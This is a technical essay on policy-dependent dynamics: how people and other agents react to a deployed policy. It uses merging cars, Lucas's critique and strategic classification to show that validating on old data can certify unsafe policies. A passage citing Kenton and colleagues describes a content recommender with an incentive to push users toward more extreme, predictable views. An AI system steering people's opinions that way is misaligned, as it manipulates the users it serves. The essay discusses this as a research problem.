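# When Other Agents Respond to a Deployed Policy: Policy-Dependent Dynamics and What Validation Can Show

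## Two ways a deployed policy changes what a system observes

Policy-dependent dynamics arise when a system's behavior changes the environment it operates in. People and other software adjust to software that recommends, lends, sets prices or drives. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued as early as 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it forecast, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). This causes trouble at release time, because engineers validate a new version of a system against records of how the world behaved around the old one, and people may respond differently to the new version.

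### States, actions, policies and kernels

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions, has standard terms for the parts of this problem. A *state* is the situation at one moment, which for a car might be the positions and speeds of everything around it. An *action* is what the system does in that state, such as braking or changing lanes. A *policy*, written π, is the rule for choosing the action. The choice may be random, so π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The *transition kernel*, P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the next state is s′ after the system takes action a in state s. Together with a reward for each step, these form a Markov decision process, the field's usual mathematical model.

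A *world model* is an estimate of how the environment behaves, and especially of the kernel. An engineer can use it to simulate a policy instead of trying it on the road.

Textbooks write the transition kernel as P(s′ | s, a), which assumes that the distribution of the next state depends on the current state and action but not on the policy that chose the action. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as the special case in which the kernel is the same for every policy, and names recommender systems and autonomous driving as applications where the assumption may fail.

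Safety proofs depend heavily on the assumption. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes what the system's outputs lead to, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification. The guarantee holds relative to the world model. It is most useful before a policy is deployed, since engineers could count the accidents of a policy already on the road. The verifier therefore needs a kernel that is accurate for the candidate policy, but the engineers have only observed the old policy.

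Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One might infer that it would fail less than once per million miles on the same kind of road. They note that this inference might stop holding if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. They also require the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification, which, read strictly, includes the drivers' reaction. This requirement seems right, but meeting it takes knowledge of how drivers will react, and records of the old policy may contain no information about that.

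Their allowance for model error assumes that the error rate is a property of the model and doesn't change with the policy. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification over n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But if the kernel changes with the policy, ε changes too, and measuring it under the old policy doesn't give its value under the new one.

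### Same kernel, other states

Suppose a navigation app's new routing rule sends a commuter down side streets instead of the main road. One extra car doesn't change how fast traffic moves on those streets, but the app's records now fill up with speed bumps and school crossings that hardly appeared in them before. This is a *visited-state shift*, a change in how often states occur without a change in the kernel.

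The standard way to keep track of it is the occupancy measure, which Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₕ γʰ Pr[sₕ = s, aₕ = a].

The quantity d is the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with a discount factor γ below 1 giving later steps h less weight. When π changes, d changes too, even if P stays the same.

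Visited-state shifts can cause serious prediction errors. For example, a world model trained on main-road driving may predict nonsense on a side street. *Live in the Moment* (2022), a paper on learned dynamics models, identifies the relevant error as the model's prediction error averaged over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Its method therefore gives past policies less weight in the training data the more their visits differ from the current policy's. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify this kind of mismatch as a data-coverage problem, which suggests collecting data from the missing states.

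Sometimes the engineers do not even need new data. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is a product,

Pr(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) ⋯

where ρ is the distribution of starting states. Divide the probability under a new policy π′ by the probability under the old policy π, and every P cancels. What remains is a product of ratios π′(a | s) / π(a | s), which the engineers know, because they wrote both policies. If they weight each recorded sequence by its ratio, the weighted average estimates how the new policy would have done. The one condition is that the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one would take.

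### Same state and action, another outcome

Traffic forecasts are the standard example of a self-defeating prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a service that predicts light traffic on a route, which leads drivers to switch to the route and fill it. The same can happen when the new routing rule reaches a million commuters at once. At eight o'clock the side street is as clear as before and the app gives the commuter the same advice, but this time she ends up in a jam. The state and the action are the same, but the outcome is different because of a *mechanism shift*, a change in the kernel itself.

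*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models the environment as a decision process whose kernel P_π and rewards r_π depend on the deployed policy π. One of the paper's motivating examples is an autonomous car that changes how pedestrians and other cars behave. Any statement about a policy's performance must therefore specify two policies, the one that acts and the one that shaped the environment. Validation on old records tests the new policy in the environment the old policy shaped, but after release the new policy runs in the environment it shapes itself.

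The cancellation that made old records useful then no longer happens. Each step leaves a factor P_π′(s′ | s, a) / P_π(s′ | s, a), and the records collected under π don't contain the numerator.

Statisticians who work with features and outcomes, rather than states and actions, make the same distinction using different terms. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, illustrate it with hospitals. A triage model may cause a covariate shift by changing which patients arrive without changing what their symptoms indicate. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission may cause a concept shift by leading staff to intervene and prevent the readmission, so that patients with the same features have different outcomes than before. An ageing population also changes a hospital's data, but this is an exogenous shift because no model caused it.

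Distinguishing these using data alone is hard. Wibowo and colleagues sort shifts by which component of the interaction changed, but they leave identifying an unknown source from observed data to future research. They also caution that a learned dynamics model can differ from the environment even when the environment hasn't changed, because the model may have been wrong from the start.

### A car that pushes into traffic

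A car merging into dense traffic makes the difference easy to compute. At each merge the car either pushes into a gap, counting on the driver behind to make room, or waits. Its policy is a single number p, the share of merges at which it pushes. Drivers yield to a push with probability

y(p) = 0.9 − 0.3p.

The figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Drivers yield about nine times in ten to a car that hardly ever pushes, but they lose patience with a car that always pushes and yield six times in ten. A push earns +1 if the driver yields and −1 if not, and the policy incurs a penalty of p²/2. A push counts as a conflict if the driver does not yield, and the safety limit on the probability of conflict is 30% per push.

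In the terms above, the state is a merge with another driver close behind, the actions are push and wait, and y(p) is the kernel's probability that a push ends in a clean merge. Drivers don't see p, but they form a view of this kind of car from repeated encounters and act on that view at the next merge.

Suppose the car has been running at p = 0.5. Drivers yield to 75% of its pushes, so the engineers build a world model in which a push succeeds with probability 0.75. The model is correct at p = 0.5. The engineers then use a verifier to find which values of p respect the limit. The model predicts a 25% chance of conflict per push at every p, so the verifier certifies every policy from 0 to 1. The true probability is 1 − y(p) = 0.1 + 0.3p, which exceeds the limit when p is above 2/3.

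| Share of merges with a push, p | Conflicts per push, world model | Conflicts per push, true | Certified | Within the 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 17.5% | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | yes | yes |
| 2/3 | 25% | 30% | yes | yes, just |
| 0.8 | 25% | 34% | yes | no |
| 1 | 25% | 40% | yes | no |

The verifier's logic is sound and the world model fits its data perfectly. In the literature review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, and this case is a clear example of why.

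At first the false certificate does no harm, because the engineers have no reason to move away from p = 0.5. With a yield rate of 0.75, a push is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, so the model predicts that a policy's value is 0.5p − p²/2. This is highest at p = 0.5, the policy already in use. A policy that is optimal for the data its own deployment produces is called performatively stable. But if the operator decides that hesitant cars are the bigger nuisance and halves the penalty to p²/4, the predicted value peaks at 0.25 when p = 1, which the certificate also covers. When that policy is deployed, drivers yield 60% of the time and the other 40% of pushes end in conflict. A push is then worth 0.2 on average, and the policy's value is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, which is worse than never pushing.

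Operators make decisions of this sort. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at the robotaxi company Waymo, on its efforts to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said the change was necessary to grow the service in San Francisco and that cars that are too passive become disruptive.

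There is also some evidence that drivers treat such cars differently from human-driven ones. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 recorded traffic scenes for moments when a human driver cut in front of another vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo (706 cases) and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car (3,172 cases), and most of the difference remained when they compared cases at similar speeds. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably. The effect is modest, though, and gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymos. The study also compares two kinds of car, and learning anything like y(p) would require comparing two policies of the same car.

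### More data from the same policy

Collecting more data at p = 0.5 would not have prevented the certificate from failing. After 100 pushes, a 95% confidence interval for the yield rate extends about 8.5 percentage points either side of 75%, and after 10,000 pushes it extends less than one point. But both intervals estimate y(0.5), and for the policy p = 1 the engineers needed y(1), which is 60%.

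The extra data can even lead to a worse decision. A cautious verifier would use the upper end of the interval for conflicts. After 100 pushes, that is about 33.5%, which is over the limit, so the verifier certifies nothing. After 10,000 pushes, it is about 25.9%, and the verifier passes p = 1 with high confidence.

Better analysis of the same records would not help, because several rules for how drivers respond could have produced them. Drivers might yield with probability 0.9 − 0.3p, as assumed here. They might ignore the policy and always yield with probability 0.75. Or they might yield more often once they learn that the car will proceed, with probability 0.6 + 0.3p. All three rules give 0.75 at p = 0.5, so they generate records with the same statistics. At p = 1, they give conflict rates of 40%, 25% and 10%, respectively.

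The car pushes at half its merges and waits at the other half, so its records also cover both actions well. Reweighting them to imitate p = 1 would count every push twice, drop every wait, and return a yield rate of 75% again. In Mandal and colleagues' account of learning from samples, the learner can access the changed environment only through the policy it has deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state that, in general, the available data provide no information about how any other model would perform once deployed.

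Engineers who doubt a kernel usually run an invariance test, which compares the kernel across periods or places. Barring false alarms, the test will pass on this car's records from January and June, both collected at p = 0.5, but p = 1 will be as dangerous as before. Why do such tests miss the danger, and could a different test detect it? If a spotless record under one policy is such weak evidence about the next, what can it mean to validate a policy?

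## How other agents' responses enter the transition kernel

The yield rate in the merge example, y(p) = 0.9 − 0.3p, combines drivers' decisions with how their cars then move. Only the decisions depend on the policy, so it helps to write the two separately.

### Fixed physics, moving responses

The responders are the people or AI systems that adapt to the deployed policy π. Let b be what they do at a given step, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the next state is s′ when the system takes action a in state s and the responders do b. T contains the physics, such as braking distances and tyre grip. Let σ_π(b | s, a) be the probability that the responders do b when the system takes action a in state s under policy π. The response rule is the function that maps π to σ_π.

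The probability that the responders do b and the next state is s′ is the product σ_π(b | s, a) T(s′ | s, a, b). If the engineers record only s, a and s′, they see the sum of this product over everything the responders might have done:

P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b σ_π(b | s, a) T(s′ | s, a, b).

This is the policy-dependent kernel. It assumes that the policy affects the next state only through a and b, which seems reasonable for a single merge. For two policies π and π′, the difference between the kernels is

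P_π′(s′ | s, a) − P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b [σ_π′(b | s, a) − σ_π(b | s, a)] T(s′ | s, a, b).

So a mechanism shift occurs only if responses change and the next state depends on those responses. If drivers honked more at a pushy car but yielded as often as before, σ_π would change but the rate of clean merges would not. The formula also limits the size of the shift, since no outcome's probability can change by more than the distribution of responses does. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the probabilities of yielding and of a clean merge both fall by 15 percentage points.

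In the merge example, b is either "yield" or "hold", and under T the outcome of a push depends only on b. The merge is always clean if the driver yields and never clean if the driver holds. Now suppose that on a wet road 4% of the drivers who try to yield brake too late. At p = 0.5, the rate of clean merges is then 0.96 × 0.75 = 72%. The rate is also 72% on a dry road at p = 0.6, because drivers then yield to 72% of pushes. An engineer who sees the rate drop from 75% to 72% can't tell from the outcomes whether the physics or the drivers changed.

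Recording b lets the engineers distinguish between the two explanations. If cameras show that 75% of drivers still tried to yield, the road is the cause. The engineers can also estimate T by pooling records from many different policies, as long as each response occurred often enough in each state. Recording b reduces what they don't know, but they still don't know σ_π′ for a policy that nobody has deployed, which is what matters here.

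The timing of the driver's reaction also matters. If the driver reacts first and the car sees the gap opening or closing before it commits, the driver's response is part of the state. A push into an opening gap then succeeds equally often under every policy, and p affects only how often gaps open. At the moment of the push, this is a visited-state shift. The transition probabilities still depend on the policy, but one step earlier, in the transition from "approaching" to "gap opening".

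### Arrows between decision rules

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. For one merge, arrows run from the car's action to the driver's response, and from both to the outcome. The graph is the same at p = 0.5 and at p = 1, so it does not represent the policy's effect on drivers.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives every ordinary, or *object-level*, variable an extra parent called a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its other parents. For an agent's decision, the mechanism variable is the agent's decision rule. Arrows between mechanism variables show that agents choose their rules based on other agents' rules and the environment. The result is called a *mechanised* graph.

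| Object-level variable | Mechanism variable | What can change the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Car pushes or waits | Policy p | The penalty on pushing; the drivers' yield rate, through the engineers' world model |
| Driver yields or holds | Yield probability σ_π | The policy p; the physics T |
| Clean merge or conflict | Physics T | Nothing else in the graph |

The kernel depends on the policy because of the arrow from p to σ_π. An arrow also runs from σ_π back to p, because the engineers choose p using a world model that they fitted to the drivers' behavior. Hammond and colleagues allow such cycles, which may have one solution, several or none.

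Some arrows are unnecessary. For example, when the operator halves the penalty on pushing, drivers who know the new p don't need to know the penalty. Hammond and colleagues derive a test that finds these arrows from the structure of the graph, assuming every agent plays a best response to the others.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same arrows to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Its simplest example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If that probability dropped to 0.1 and the mouse found out, it would start going left.

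Drivers are agents by this test. A thermostat is not, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process counts as an agent and the frozen policy it produces generally doesn't. This matters when the responders are AI systems, because a rival company's cars might treat a pushier car exactly as before for months, then all respond at once after their next software update.

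### Whether the responders know

Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions by whether agents learn of them before choosing their decision rules, regardless of the order of play. If they do, the intervention is *pre-policy*, and the agents can adapt their rules to it. Otherwise it is *post-policy*, and their rules stay as they were.

They illustrate this with a job market. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard-working one 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one, but its automated hiring system uses only whether an applicant went to university. In one equilibrium, everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

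If a lottery sends half of the workers to university at random and the firm knows this, a degree no longer indicates anything about the worker, so the firm does best by hiring everyone. Hammond and colleagues calculate that a worker's expected payoff is then 4.25. Under the same lottery, if the firm doesn't know and keeps hiring only graduates, half the workers get a job, but their degree reduces their payoff by 1.5 on average. The others get nothing, so the expected payoff is 1.75.

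The merge example works the same way. Suppose the operator changes p from 0.5 to 1 overnight and tells no one. The next morning, drivers still act on the expectations they formed at p = 0.5, so they yield to 75% of pushes. With the halved penalty, the policy at first earns exactly what the world model predicted, and the loss appears only once drivers learn of the change. A one-day trial would therefore appear to confirm the false certificate.

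Some drivers will usually learn of the change before others. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, point out that earlier work had assumed an intervention was visible to every agent or to none, and extend the theory to interventions that only some agents see. The conflict rate rises linearly from 25% when no drivers have adapted to p = 1 to 40% when all have, and it reaches the 30% limit when a third have adapted.

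Mishra and colleagues also model commitment, in which one agent gains an advantage by fixing its policy before the game begins. Suppose drivers yield to a car with probability 0.6 + 0.3p, where p is how likely they think the car is to proceed. If the operator announced that the car would always proceed, raising p from 0.5 to 1, the yield rate would rise from 75% to 90%. Making the same policy change secretly would leave the rate at 75%, at least at first.

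### Why the mechanisms are not independent

Much of causal machine learning relies on the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. It holds that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one provides no information about another. In the standard example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere, so a researcher can learn it in one country and use it in another.

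Engineers make the same assumption when they put a new policy into a simulator fitted to the old one and change nothing else. The arrow from p to σ_π violates both parts of the principle. Changing p changes how drivers respond, and someone who knows the response rule can work out the yield rate from p. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the principle fails for any mechanism that is an agent's decision rule or that matters strategically to one. Methods built on the principle are therefore restricted to data from systems without agents. Kenton and colleagues hope that identifying the arrows that violate it will let people keep using those methods on the rest of a system. In the merge example, the rest would be T, which doesn't change when drivers' behavior does.

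Overlooking such an arrow can reverse a conclusion about safety. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal for content recommenders, which may have an incentive to push users toward more extreme and therefore more predictable views. The proposal was to reward the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. According to the ordinary causal graph, this removes the recommender's incentive to influence the user's opinions. But developers commonly fit user models to past clicks, so a change in how people react to recommended content changes the predicted clicks, and through them the recommender's policy. The recommender is then adapting to its own influence on people, and the ordinary graph does not show whether this is happening.

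### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, illustrated it with a car. If you test the car on a flat, dry road, you can find a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the top speed. That relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo described such a relation as having little *autonomy*, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy because they describe parts of the car regardless of what the other parts do.

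Haavelmo calls a relation *confluent* if it is derived by combining others, and such a relation is never more autonomous than the ones it came from. The merge example has two basic relations, the drivers' y = 0.9 − 0.3p and the operator's p = 0.5. Combining them gives y = 0.75, which is what the engineers' world model learned. When the operator replaces p = 0.5 with p = 1, the drivers' relation still holds, but y = 0.75 is wrong.

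Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's *potential* influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its *factual* influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular set of data it accounts for. In the car's records p never varies, so its factual influence is zero, but its potential influence is up to 30 percentage points of yield rate. An engineer who keeps only the variables that improve the fit would drop p from the model and couldn't tell from the data that this was a mistake.

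For the same reason, a relation that is not autonomous may hold in the data for years if nobody changes what it depends on. Haavelmo thought that distinguishing basic relations from derived ones required knowledge of the phenomena and realistic assumptions about them, as well as logic, and he called constructing autonomous systems "an art".

*Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, published by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, records a disagreement about what should carry over to a new regime. Haavelmo suggested that the link between past and future may be the value of a parameter, not the expected value of y for a given x. Another contributor asked what an equation could give other than that expected value. In the merge example, this objection is right if x is the policy, since 0.9 − 0.3p is the expected yield rate for a given p. But Haavelmo is right if x is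 a single push, because the expected result of a push changes from 75% to 60% between regimes while the numbers 0.9 and 0.3 stay the same.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used this concern to criticize how economists advised governments. They would fit equations to past data, insert a proposed policy and simulate the result. Lucas argued that even equations that were correct before a policy change may not hold afterwards, because people make decisions based on what they expect, and a new policy gives them reason to revise their expectations. He accepted that the models forecast well in the short run but argued that this was no evidence that they could evaluate policies.

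One of his cases is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. With a credit of Ψ, a machine with a list price of 1 costs 1 − Ψ. A year later, a fraction δ of it has worn out, and the remaining 1 − δ is worth what the same amount of new equipment then costs. If the credit is still in force, that cost is lower, so the firm's machine is worth less than it would be if the credit had expired. A temporary credit therefore gives firms more reason to buy now than a permanent one does.

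Let q be the probability that a credit which is absent this year appears next year, and v the probability that a credit in force continues. When the credit is on, a firm saves Ψ(1 + r) in next year's money, where r is the cost of capital, and expects to lose Ψv(1 − δ) in resale value. When the credit is off, it expects to lose Ψq(1 − δ) by buying too early. Switching the credit on therefore raises the stock of equipment that firms want in proportion to

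1 + r + (q − v)(1 − δ).

Lucas used r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15.

| How the credit behaves, as firms understand it | q | v | 1 + r + (q − v)(1 − δ) | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly ever offered, permanent once offered | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0.2 | 0 | 1.31 | 4.5 |
| Offered very often, always withdrawn after a year | 1 | 0 | 1.99 | about 7 |

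The standard estimates at the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every credit as permanent. For a credit meant to be temporary, the true effect could have been several times larger than they estimated.

In the notation above, the state is whether the credit is on this year, π is the government's rule for switching it on and off, and b is what firms buy. Firms in the same state buy different amounts under different rules, so σ_π depends on π. Lucas calculated the factors of 4.5 and 7 rather than measuring them, and he assumed that firms know the rule and adjust fully within a year. He expected more realistic delays to reduce the 4.5 somewhat. He also thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to work out what firms had believed about the actual credit of 1962, because the policy was new.

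Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's own strategy is vulnerable to the logic of his critique. Grossman's remedy is to model policy as the result of choices too. In the merge example, this would mean explaining why the operator halved the penalty. Drivers who see the complaints about hesitant cars might expect pushier cars before the operator has decided anything.

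### Is this only a missing state variable?

A sceptic could reply that the kernel was fixed all along, and that the engineers defined the state without including what drivers learn from experience. If the state includes this, the kernel no longer needs to depend on the policy.

The reply is mathematically correct. Suppose each driver keeps an estimate m of how often these cars push, and yields with probability 0.9 − 0.3m. After each encounter, m moves one hundredth of the way toward 1 if the car pushed, or toward 0 if it waited. With m in the state, the kernel is the same for every p, because the policy influences m only through the car's actions. The mechanism shift has become a visited-state shift, since a car that always pushes moves m to values near 1 that its predecessor never reached. Kenton and colleagues interpret mechanism variables similarly. If the mouse plays the game repeatedly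 and learns from earlier rounds, its decision rule is the one it settles on after learning.

The larger model also describes how quickly drivers respond. If m starts at 0.5 and the car begins to push every time, m passes 2/3 at a driver's 41st encounter, and the chance of conflict then passes 30%. For a driver who meets one of these cars each week, that takes more than nine months. The fixed rule y(p) omits this delay, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning a trial.

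But the engineers can't observe m. Their records contain s, a and s′, and averaging over the unknown m gives

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_m Pr(m | s, a) P(s′ | s, m, a).

The distribution of m depends on the policies that drivers have met before, so the kernel for the recorded variables still depends on the policy. Lucas had the same difficulty with firms, whose purchases depended on unrecorded expectations, and he had to assume how firms form those expectations before he could test anything. A full log of a fleet's merges might substitute for m, but it would omit what drivers learned from other companies' cars and from each other. Even a perfect record of m would contain almost no drivers with m near 1 if it were collected at p = 0.5.

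Responders may also react to a policy before any interaction with it. If the operator announces on the news that its cars will be pushier, m can jump from 0.5 to nearly 1 overnight, before anyone has encountered the new behavior. A rival company could run the new software in its own simulator and adapt before the two fleets meet. A model in which m changes only through encounters will get these cases wrong.

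Lucas gives a similar example involving household spending. Suppose people estimate their lasting income as a weighted average of past incomes, which can be the best available forecast in ordinary times. The government then announces a permanent income supplement. People who understand the announcement immediately raise their spending by the full amount that a lasting increase justifies, but an equation fitted to their past behavior predicts a gradual rise. If, for illustration, the discount factor is 0.95 and the weights shrink by 30% for each year further back, the equation predicts about a third of the true increase in the first year.

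The sceptic can add the announcement, or the policy itself, to the state. The kernel is then fixed again, but P(s′ | s, a, π) is just P_π(s′ | s, a) in another notation, and the records still contain only one value of π. Enlarging the state is the right solution when responders react to something that both they and the car have seen in the last few seconds, such as the car trying twice to push past the same driver in a queue. It doesn't help much with announcements, or with reputations, which build up out of the car's sight.

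### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show how easily a standard measure of performance overlooks all this. In each round t a learner takes an action xₜ and receives a reward fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. The learner sees only the reward for the action it took. The usual measure, *regret*, compares the learner's total with the best single action y, changing one round at a time and leaving the history as it was:

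regret = max_y Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y) − Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

*Policy regret* supposes that the learner had played y from the start, so that the others would have responded to y throughout:

policy regret = max_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y) − Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

We can apply this to the merging car by treating a choice of p as the action, using the halved penalty, and counting only merges after drivers have settled into their response. At p = 0.5 the car earns 0.1875 per merge. The best constant policy, once drivers have adapted to it, is p ≈ 0.47, which earns about 0.1882, so the policy regret over 10,000 merges is about 7. The ordinary regret is 625, because it assumes that drivers would go on yielding to 75% of pushes at p = 1, which would earn 0.25 per merge. This regret suggests that the operator should have pushed every time, but once drivers had adapted, doing so would have earned −0.05 per merge, or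 2,375 less in total than the car did earn.

The operator can estimate the regret from logged merges because it concerns the drivers the car actually met. Policy regret depends on fₜ(y, …, y), the reward after a history that never happened, so the operator can't estimate it from the log without further assumptions.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that if the other agents can remember everything, no learning algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because one early mistake can worsen every later round. If the other agents remember only a fixed number of recent rounds, such a guarantee is possible, and their method achieves it by repeating each action long enough for the other agents to forget earlier ones. For example, if a company's cars drive aggressively in their first week and other drivers never forgive it, the company may collect years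 of data on resentful drivers but none on how those drivers would have treated cars that were courteous from the start.

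## Strategic classification: how individuals respond to a published rule

The drivers' response rule in the merge example was an assumption. Researchers in strategic classification try to derive such rules from people's interests. If an institution knows what people gain from a favorable decision and how much money or effort they need to change their data, it can work out how they would respond to a decision rule that nobody has used yet.

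### The institution moves first

*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a move and the other, the follower, sees it before responding. The email provider leads by choosing the filter's weights w, and the senders follow by rewriting their messages. Some earlier models had both sides move at once, which makes sense only if senders know nothing about the filter. In practice, senders can learn about it by testing which messages get through.

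The model treats all senders, honest and abusive, as a single player. In one simple version, this player minimizes a message's spam score w·x plus ρ/2 times the squared distance by which it changes the message's features. It does best by shifting every message by −w/ρ, so the words the filter penalizes most change the most. The provider can allow for this shift when it chooses w.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old emails from four collections and tested them on later emails. Their best filter did significantly better than a standard support vector machine in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It did only slightly better against a filter from a model in which both sides move at once, with 16 comparisons in its favor and 14 against. But the senders wrote these emails without facing the new filters, so the test shows that the filters cope better with how spam changed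 over the years, but not how senders would have responded to them.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, let each person respond individually. Their opening example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents can then fill the attic with unread books. In the model, the institution publishes a classifier f, which returns 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". A person with features x then reports the x′ that maximizes

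f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. Going from −1 to 1 is worth 2, so people who would otherwise face rejection move if the cheapest accepted report costs them less than 2, and stay where they are if not. The institution wants its decision on x′ to match the correct decision for the original x. Its best classifier, once it counts these replies, is the leader's half of a *Stackelberg equilibrium*.

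The institution could also try to keep f secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this fragile, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from who gets accepted.

How hard it is to find the best classifier depends on what it costs people to change their features. Hardt and colleagues call the cost of changing from x to x′ *separable* if it has the form c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}, as when parents who own 50 books and want 100 pay only for the other 50. The accepted x′ with the lowest c₂ is then the least costly target for everyone, and a rule affects who gets in only through that c₂ value. A threshold on c₂ therefore does as well as any other rule, and an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal one from labeled examples. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs make moving between any two sets of features free in one direction,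 which seems unrealistic.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, without separability, getting very close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, even when the cost is an ordinary distance. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) constructs a very simple class of classifiers that no amount of data makes learnable once people respond, even with simple costs.

### A score threshold

With a single score, we can work out the whole response by hand. Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with 0.6 or more are qualified. To keep the numbers simple, let acceptance be worth 1 instead of 2, and let raising one's reported score cost 5 per unit. Applicants will then raise their reported scores by up to 0.2 to be accepted, since 5 × 0.2 = 1.

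| Threshold | True scores of those who raise their report | Share of applicants who get in | Unqualified share of those who get in | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 60% | 1 in 3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 50% | 1 in 5 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 40% | none | 0.25 |

A threshold of 0.6 would classify everyone correctly if nobody responded to it, but applicants do respond, and a third of those admitted are unqualified. A threshold of 0.8 admits all the qualified applicants and no one else. However, those who start between 0.6 and 0.8 must raise their scores to get in, at an average cost of 0.5, even though they were already qualified.

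*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this price, called the *social burden*, which is the average of the least each qualified person would have to pay to get in. The paper shows that making a classifier more robust to strategic behavior also widens the gap in cost between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Suppose a second group of applicants pays 10 per unit. At a threshold of 0.6, the burden is zero for both groups. At 0.8, it is 0.25 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and the second group's qualified applicants below 0.7 don't find it worth applying.

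The response also changes how reported scores relate to qualification. Before the rule, everyone with a score of 0.6 was qualified. With the threshold at 0.6, a fifth of all applicants report exactly 0.6, and almost none of them are qualified. P(qualified | reported score = 0.6) has fallen from 1 to about 0, which is a mechanism shift.

With the threshold at 0.8, however, everyone who reports 0.8 or more is qualified, just as before. Nobody reports a score between 0.6 and 0.8 any more, so the share of people who are qualified is unchanged at every score still reported. If an institution took this as evidence that applicants don't game their scores and lowered the threshold to 0.7, one in five of the people it accepted would be unqualified.

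The perfect result at 0.8 also depends on qualified applicants acting strategically. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) assumes that only people who deserve rejection do so, to avoid designing spam filters that work only if legitimate senders also rewrite their emails. Under that assumption, a threshold of 0.8 rejects every qualified applicant between 0.6 and 0.8, a fifth of all applicants. Lowering the threshold accepts one unqualified applicant for each additional qualified one, so every threshold gets at least 20% of decisions wrong.

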